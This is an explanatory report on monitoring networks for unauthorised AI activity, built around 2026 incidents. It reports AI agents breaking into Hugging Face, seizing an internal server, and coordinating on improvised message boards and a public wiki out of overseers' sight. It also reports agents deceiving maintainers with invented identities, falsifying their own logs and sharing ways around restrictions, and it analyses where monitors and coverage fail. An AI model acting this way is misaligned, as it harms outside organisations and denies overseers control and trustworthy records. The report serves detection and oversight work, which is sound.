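# Monitoring networks for detecting unauthorised AI activity: design, coverage gaps and false alarms

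## What counts as unauthorised AI activity, and who can see it

A monitoring network for unauthorised AI activity is a group of organisations that record what AI systems do, share those records, and alert one another when a system acts without permission. Its members can include AI developers, cloud providers, organisations whose systems an AI might enter, independent researchers and governments. Some parts of such a network already operate, while others have only been proposed.

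Monitoring networks are needed because of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, code execution or online accounts. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says the most capable agents can plan and carry out long series of actions, keep memory from one session to the next and work with other agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and disclosures from other developers followed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised action that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The executive's wider tally came to more than 80, and about half of the incidents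 reached an outside party. These counts are rough because they come from one vendor, but if they are close to right, people outside the AI companies had many chances to notice unauthorised activity.

### A working definition

Unauthorised AI activity means actions by an AI system that the people responsible for it did not permit, whatever the system's motive. The responsible party is primarily the operator, the organisation running the agent at the time, which may be its developer, a testing body or a customer. The definition leaves out motive because investigators can rarely establish it. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed every run of the tests covered in its *Incident Report* (2026) and still could not establish how far its agents had treated the live internet as part of a fictional exercise.

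Older security rules fit such cases badly because they describe an incident as something that happens to a computer system, and here the system is the source. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST, the US standards agency, that federal incident definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm.

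Deliberate misuse is, in principle, different from unauthorised AI activity. A criminal who tells an agent to steal passwords is its operator and is responsible for the theft, because the agent does what he asked. Hijacking makes this distinction less clear. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads them may follow them. US agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed and exclude them from their official definition of a control incident. But the operator did not permit these actions, so they are still unauthorised. There is also a practical reason to include them. A specialist at the identity-security firm BeyondTrust pointed out in a sponsored article, summarised in Arabic in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, that an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident occurs.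 The investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a list of actions to work from.

An ordinary software fault is a mistake in fixed logic, so it repeats. A backup script with a mistyped folder name deletes the wrong files every time it runs. An AI agent interprets an objective, and Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* notes that the interpretation depends on context, prompting and the information available at the moment. The agent may act differently when run again, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this difficulty among the problems that a NIST workshop identified.

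Faults and unauthorised actions often occur together, though. The Mitiga executive explains in TechRadar that, in Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The open connection was a fault, and the agents' entry into real organisations' systems was unauthorised activity because nobody at Anthropic had meant to allow it.

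The remaining category is behaviour that surprises the user but breaks no limit, such as an agent booking a cheaper flight by an odd route. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that much of what companies call rogue belongs here, because the actions were unexpected but not restricted. Higgins says OpenAI's agents do not appear to have had any rule against entering outside servers. This is a fair complaint about companies that never set limits, but an action can be unauthorised even if no rule forbids it. Few employers have a written rule against staff breaking into other firms' computers, and nobody takes that as consent.

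### An agent writes to a maintainer

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* offers a test of how much an operator's silence permits. An operator may allow a research agent to inspect code without allowing it to contact the code's maintainer. The agent could then find a flaw and email the maintainer without being asked.

If the operator's instructions ruled out contact with outsiders, the email is unauthorised. If they told the agent to report flaws to whoever could fix them, the email is authorised, even if it startles the recipient. If they covered neither, the answer depends on what the task implied. Reading code does not require writing to anyone, and a message draws the operator into an exchange with a stranger, so the sensible reading is that the agent needed permission and had none. The email may be polite, accurate and useful, which makes the case minor, but it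 is still unauthorised. The US agencies' definition tends to support this reading, since it covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with external parties.

A much more serious version of the example happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs it found 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, proposed a malicious change to the code, and used invented identities to press for approval, but a maintainer refused the change. AISI classed the actions as unsanctioned even though it had deliberately allowed internet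 access so that agents could download tools, had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and disagreed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he thought that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes in them, which he calls "genie behavior". Both descriptions can be true, because the prompt had a gap and nobody at the institute had agreed to strangers being deceived. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout describes the general problem, in which the instructions set one boundary and the technology enforces another. What an agent can technically do is therefore a poor guide to what its operator permitted.

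The example poses a problem for monitoring because the maintainer sees only an email and can't tell from it whether the agent had permission to send it. That has to be checked against the operator's record of the task, and an operator that never wrote down the agent's limits will have trouble doing so.

### The dispute over "rogue"

News reports, and some of the companies, described the agents of 2026 as "rogue", a word many security specialists dislike. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News (2026), Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their sandboxes, or sealed-off test environments, had extremely lax security. In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who is also a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face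 attack an example of negligence.

In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the label gives vendors a scapegoat and distracts regulators from enforcing liability for flawed deployments. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a technology law scholar objects that “rogue” headlines suggest the developers could have done little. The scholar argues that anyone who leaves software's limits unspecified should expect it to try every option. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but takes the researchers' growing concern seriously.

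Practitioners say they have seen such behaviour before. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin described an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a basic exercise. He said his team had to learn to add guardrails and rules of engagement. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built.

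People who see early loss of control in the same events are worried about oversight, and need not claim that the agents had aims of their own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that persistently pursues an assigned task can meet that definition. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* traces how behaviour that people first discussed as agents getting around safeguards became evidence that capable systems may be hard to control at all.

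The predictions go much further than the incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, told the Associated Press that one possible route is for an agent to obtain computing power from an outside provider and then run where its developer cannot switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, finds this unrealistic because the leading models need massive data centres and very little infrastructure in the world could host them.

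The British case partly supports both sides. AISI concedes that its own choices helped enable the behaviour, and that a misconfigured prompt made the task look unsolvable in some runs. But agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompt alone would not have prevented it. The evidence on severity favours the sceptics for now. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control into Deviation (some harm or inconvenience, below the scale of a national emergency), Bounded (great damage that is hard but possible to contain) and Strict (human extinction). AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, which makes its case a Deviation at most. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether better-built environments will contain more capable agents, which one summer of incidents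 cannot settle.

A network would look for somewhat different things under each view. If the incidents are engineering failures, it would watch the boundary around an agent for excessive permissions, unintended routes to the internet, and abrupt changes in how the agent uses its tools. TechRadar's interview with Montel gives two examples of such changes, a burst of high-frequency requests to other software and a scan through local directories. If the incidents are early loss of control, the network would also look for signs that an agent is becoming hard to stop or retrieve, such as computing that no accountable customer ordered, accounts that the agent opened for itself, messages between agents, tampering with logs, and the same pattern at several operators. Thickstun's objection is useful here even if he is wrong about the danger, because if few data centres can host a leading model, there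 are few places to search for a stray copy.

The two camps' lists overlap enough for monitoring to start before they settle their disagreement. When someone publicly challenged the British agent's proposed code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Both camps have reason to want a record of that. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

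### Where an agent leaves traces

An observation point is a place where someone can record traces of an agent. A signal is a recorded trace that is evidence of unauthorised AI activity. There are four main observation points, and each gives a partial view.

| Observation point | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's logs | The task and its limits, the agent's steps and tool calls, its written reasoning, traffic leaving the operator's machines | What happened inside the target's systems |
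| A cloud provider | Customer accounts, payments, computing use, network connections | The agent's task, and often whether an agent is running at all |
| The target's systems | Logins, credentials, files opened, changes made | Which AI system acted, who ran it and what they had permitted |
| The public web | Posts, messages, new accounts, proposed code changes | Anything private, and proof that an AI produced the material |

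The operator's logs hold the most detail, but the agent may be able to alter them. The Mitiga executive notes in TechRadar that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends that targets rely on logs written by their own systems. An agent's account of its own conduct therefore needs checking. The same article criticises the US guidance for omitting identity records, such as access tokens and service accounts, from the layers it tells operators to monitor.

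Target logs can also miss unauthorised activity. As Eurasia Review observes, a legitimate account can have permission to use a tool even when the task does not authorise every use of it, so the log may show a valid login and nothing unusual. ExecutiveGov reports a similar finding from the NIST workshop, that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture unauthorised agent actions.

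In the British case, several people saw part of the activity. On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The institute had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran. A maintainer saw the suspicious code change and rejected it. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. These outsiders had the code and the false identities, but the transcripts that explained them were at the institute.

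### Four jobs and four measures

Turning such fragments into an account that people can act on requires recording, comparing, attributing and warning. There is little settled practice for any of these four jobs. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on methods, including incident monitoring.

Recording means keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them, and keeping them long enough to investigate activity that is discovered late. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. An organisation that deletes its logs after a month would have lost its record of the tip by then.

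Comparing records makes it possible to reconstruct one event from several observation points and to find the same pattern in different organisations. It fails when organisations describe similar events in different terms. Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example in which one company reports a safety anomaly, another a cyber incident and a third a research artefact. Comparison also needs a steady supply of information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority. A network that receives only formal notices will cover only events that somebody has already judged serious.

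Attribution means establishing which AI system acted and who was running it. The British institute could match each action to a model because it ran the tests, but a maintainer facing a set of invented identities could not. Attribution is also harder when the model, the cloud service and the agent's tools come from different companies, because the evidence is scattered among them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at the NIST workshop asked for clear responsibilities across vendors.

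Warning means telling the people an incident has affected and those the next one might affect. Before publishing its account, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the code, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had interacted with.

Four measures describe how well a network detects unauthorised activity. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is how common real cases are among everything the network monitors. It can vary enormously. The institute's deliberately permissive tests produced 10 cases in 122 runs, while Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Coverage is the share of relevant AI activity that at least one observation point records and someone examines. A monitor can have an excellent detection rate on the logs it receives,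 but the network can still miss most cases if most agents run unmonitored.

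## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: who saw what, and when

OpenAI's agents left traces of the July break-in at all four kinds of observation point. OpenAI staff had looked into related activity two weeks before the breach, and Hugging Face staff detected and ended the intrusion on their own. But nobody established that the intruders were OpenAI's agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

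The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline. But they could fetch software packages from a server inside its research network, and they misused that server to message each other and reach the internet.

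| Date (2026) | The agents | OpenAI's staff | Hugging Face's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reach the internet during training runs | See message-board use and forbidden internet access | No known alert |
| 27 June | Scan the research network | Trace an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue | No known alert |
| 4–7 July | Overload the package server | Find the server compromised, rebuild it, restart tests | No known alert |
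| 8–10 July | Get online again, start a new board, find Hugging Face credentials | No known alert | No known alert |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | No known alert | Detect the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Still running in OpenAI's tests | Ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected | Disclose the intrusion, attacker unknown |
| 19 July | Compromise more of OpenAI's own systems | Receive an alert and begin stopping the tests | No known contact that day |
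| 20 July | Lose access as the shutdown continues | Find Hugging Face credentials and get in touch | Reply that they have already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | – | Announce that OpenAI's models were responsible | – |

### OpenAI's early alerts

On 12 May, an agent left the first message, a note on the package server asking for a file it lacked for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents going online where the rules forbade it. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

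On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. Two weeks before the breach, the responders had worked out that the scan came from an ExploitGym run and that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. An alert the next day brought in responders, who found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running early on 6 July. That day OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

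*OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had cleared the message board by 6 July and believed it had fixed the problem. The rebuild erased the old messages, but OpenAI's later report says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. The staff who responded on 27 June had identified the board, but their finding seems never to have reached those leaders, so they had no reason to look for a new board.

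Agents were online again within minutes of midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages by a different method. OpenAI reports no alert from then until 19 July, although the activity was conspicuous. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours of the main board. On 10 July an agent posted Hugging Face credentials, 14 by OpenAI's count, that users had left exposed on the web. Nobody was reading these messages, so OpenAI missed clear evidence on its own server, a day before the break-in, of an interest in Hugging Face's accounts.

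Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), concluded that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. In June, responders understood an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI missed the later signs in July, when no alert reached anyone. A rule about when to stop a test would address the June failure, but the July failure called for a monitor that reads the messages agents write to each other.

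Such a monitor could sensibly have started with agents stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved. Only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were unsolved, but OpenAI found that unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

### Was OpenAI's monitoring switched off?

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it runs now would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been in place. This system examines an agent's written reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI already had monitoring of this kind, but had concentrated it on the coding agents its staff use and applied it much less to research tests. OpenAI does not say that anyone turned off a monitor that had been covering ExploitGym. Its ordinary security monitoring was working and produced the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters against hacking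 requests.

The problem was therefore one of coverage. Nobody had pointed the most suitable monitor at the most dangerous tests.

The timing in OpenAI's claim is plausible. Agents were using the new board from 8 July and did not extract data from Hugging Face's systems until 04:38 on 11 July. They also wrote openly about what they had found, with one noting in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" But the claim is OpenAI's own estimate of how its new system would have handled an event the company had already studied closely, and OpenAI does not say how many harmless runs it would have flagged. The outside investigators could not check the estimate because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit.

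Even paging staff promptly would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests, and the staff on call in June chose not to stop them. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they are paged about a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule might have made more difference in June than a better monitor, because the responders already knew that the alert was real.

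### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from the operator. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security records. The system flagged the agents' intrusion because several signals fitted together, not because of any single alarm.

The agents entered on Saturday 11 July. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". This suggests it did so on Monday 13 July, the day it cut the agents off, though the disclosure does not give the time of the first alert. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that at least one signal went unanswered over the weekend.

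The agents were working from an outside sandbox on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's technical timeline. Hugging Face therefore could not have noticed the first two days of the attack in its own systems, and accounts that start the attack on 9 July can make the company look slower than it was. The timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

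The outside sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out. Dubach gives 04:01 on 9 July for the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox, while OpenAI puts the first code execution in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30. If these were the same machine, one reconstruction is wrong by more than four hours.

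Hugging Face first tried to work out what the agents had done by analysing the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face also had clues about who was responsible. The agents seemed to be running on software built for security research. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test. These clues suggested that somebody was testing a model's hacking skills, but did not show that it was OpenAI. The disclosure did not identify the model, but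 said it might be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model with none. Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement.

The agents also left traces on the public web, where they stored files and stolen data in public repositories. During the attack, these files were visible to anyone who knew where to look. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 of these items. HiddenLayer wrote it as a companion to Hugging Face's timeline, after both the break-in and the attribution were public.

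### How the two companies matched their evidence

The two companies were in touch before they realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible for the intrusion, contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after reading the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, following an earlier presentation by OpenAI.

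At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package server's identity and permissions. The alert did not concern Hugging Face, but it led responders to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems.

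On 20 July responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. These matches showed that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

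The address of the package server was probably Hugging Face's most valuable signal, because it led directly to the operator. OpenAI does not say when the address was discovered, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face had it, or knew whose it was, when Hugging Face published its disclosure. The disclosure listed no addresses, accounts or credentials that other companies could have checked against their own logs.

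The gap lasted between five and nine days, depending on which events mark its start and end. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (The Record) reports five days between the two public announcements. *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Reuters report that the attacker went unidentified for about a week, which fits the seven days between the lockout and the match. Identifying the agents took nine days from their entry on 11 July.

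When an attacker is unidentified, people are likely to guess at its motive and nationality. Schneier thinks the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. After the actual source was identified, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

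OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model.

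The figure of 1,200 looks more reliable because a text search for transcripts that mentioned the board returned 1,196. Deciding whether an agent took part in the attack required interpreting its actions, and the investigators had to leave much of that work to AI tools that made mistakes. The attack was still collective under any interpretation. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in.

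OpenAI supplied all the main records, set the dates and could redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They had only about 285 transcripts on the first two visits, and they substantially revised their findings after OpenAI gave them more.

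They tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good evidence that the transcripts and the message archive are consistent with each other, but the test cannot detect activity missing from both, and OpenAI supplied both. Hugging Face's evidence provides a partial outside check, because the transcripts show agents losing access on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it cut them off.

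The records may not be fully trustworthy. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own tool use, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors check. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Otherwise they conflict, and the agents could have misled OpenAI's monitors as well.

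OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators looked almost entirely at the last week of it. They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation. The account of the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its agents' work therefore depends on what the two companies have chosen to publish.

### When a shared channel would have helped

An industry proposal later described the SAFE exchange, a common warning channel for AI developers and the organisations they might affect. If such a channel had existed in late June and early July, OpenAI could have used it to report that its agents were passing messages and had taken over an internal server. Hugging Face would have learned something about what such agents can do, but a general warning would probably not have led it to fix flaws it did not know it had. The people who most needed the information worked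 at OpenAI. If the leaders who handled the July outage had known what the June responders found, they would have had grounds to keep the tests paused, or at least to check the new server for messages.

Between 8 and 10 July a channel would have changed almost nothing, because OpenAI was not reading the evidence it had and Hugging Face had not yet been attacked. The one exception is the 14 leaked credentials, all of which the agent found in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Anyone searching for exposed passwords could have reported them without knowing that AI agents were involved. Cancelling them would have removed one of the agents' ways in, though perhaps not the only one.

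Once the attack was under way, the speed of the response depended on Hugging Face's weekend alerting. If responders had identified OpenAI's server on the Saturday and had a number to call, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at the source while Hugging Face secured its own systems. But the responders first had to examine the signals, and they seem to have started on the Monday.

A channel between Hugging Face and AI developers would have saved the most time between 13 and 20 July. Hugging Face was replacing stolen credentials, and agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials on OpenAI's message board since 10 July. Hugging Face could have circulated a scrambled fingerprint of each stolen credential, without revealing the credential itself, and every AI developer could have searched its logs for a match. That might have identified OpenAI on 13 or 14 July, if OpenAI had included its research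 systems in the search.

By then, Hugging Face was safe from these agents, but OpenAI was not. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control. If OpenAI had made the connection on 14 July, it would have had five days to stop the tests and remove the material.

By 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were already talking, so they did not need a special channel. The disclosure had described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on security-research software, and OpenAI had been running swarms of agents on hacking tests that same weekend. OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe. It could probably have identified the intruder by searching its package server for "Hugging Face".

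## The German wiki and the Medicare portal: incidents found by outsiders or reported late

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days and disclosed the attack the same week. Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents took months to come out. Beginning in May, agents filled an almost abandoned German wiki with messages to each other, and the public learned of it in September from outside researchers. In June, an agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. The government learned of it when OpenAI emailed 84 days later.

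### A message board on a forgotten wiki

DSEwiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In the decade before agents began leaving links there on 24 May, it had received about 20 edits, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were taking timed tests that required them to look things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and sources. Some also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that the researchers who found the posts think OpenAI had told the agents to read the web without posting anything. If so, even the harmless messages were unauthorised.

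A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after they began, and deleted them as spam. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and posted backup copies when they saw that the moderator was deleting pages. The moderator seems to have been the first person to detect the activity, but someone clearing spam from a hobby site has little reason to ask what kind of program sent it, and no obvious place to report it.

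Apparently nobody outside OpenAI recognised the posts as the work of AI agents until late August, when four researchers did: Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale. After the Hugging Face attack they had decided to search the open web for other agents. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, then ran a script to check its suggestions, which included old wikis. They used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted.

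The published totals differ a little. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news on 4 September. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki and 18,000 including a few other sites.

### Signs of AI, and of OpenAI

Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that the agents worked at superhuman speed and focused on the kind of technical question AI companies use in tests. The speed shows only that a program was posting, which could also be true of ordinary spam. The content is stronger evidence of AI agents. The writers called themselves and each other agents, passed on answers, and changed tactics when the moderator deleted their pages. Some kept what SiliconANGLE calls "heartbeat" pages, which helped them work out when their sessions were about to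 end. Neither an advertising program nor a person would have a use for such a page. A hoaxer with a language model could have produced something similar, but only by running it for weeks on a site with almost no readers.

The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was weaker at first. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the researchers made an educated guess from the posts alone. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers.

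The best clue was in the wiki's visitor records. On 21 June the site began receiving visits from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco, with browsing patterns like a person's, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. That is the natural reading, but Willison's timeline also shows a last burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July, so if staff did step in, they did not stop every agent from coming back.

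OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own, but it is still unclear when the company found out. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The visitor records suggest that someone at OpenAI was looking at the wiki 75 days before the story appeared. Both accounts could be true if the people who looked in June never told the officials, as seems to have happened with the June alert in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not immediately answer when reporters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

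Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had tried to look into similar activity more widely and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI says that claims its legal team discouraged investigation are false.

OpenAI says it classed the wiki incident as research because it regarded the posts as misalignment, the industry's term for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, and it had usually reported misalignment in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, as a security incident. The explanation is plausible, but the choice of category affected other people, because a security response usually includes telling the owner of the affected system, while a research publication may come out months later and never reach them.

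On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI about DSEwiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Two days later Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who hosts DSEwiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI still had not contacted him. EU law requires companies to report some incidents of this kind to the regulator, but US law at the time did not require OpenAI to disclose the episode.

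### Volunteers look for more sites

The four researchers published their data with their report, and other people used it to look for the same agents elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites the report had not mentioned. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, the group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

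Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23 credible finds. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to counted more than ten. Most of the investigators found the same core set of editable wikis, text-storage sites, and link-shortening services run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Axios notes that most finds consisted of a handful of posts, so the total depends heavily on how much evidence a searcher requires before counting a site.

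To rule out people and ordinary bots, the searchers mostly relied on matches with the wiki. Many looked for identical strings of data posted on another site at around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some could also trace posts to Azure addresses. One match might be a coincidence, but a person or a spam program is very unlikely to reproduce an agent's long string of data in the same week and on the same topic. The timing matters because the wiki data became public on 4 September, so only someone already reading the wiki could have copied its phrases in June.

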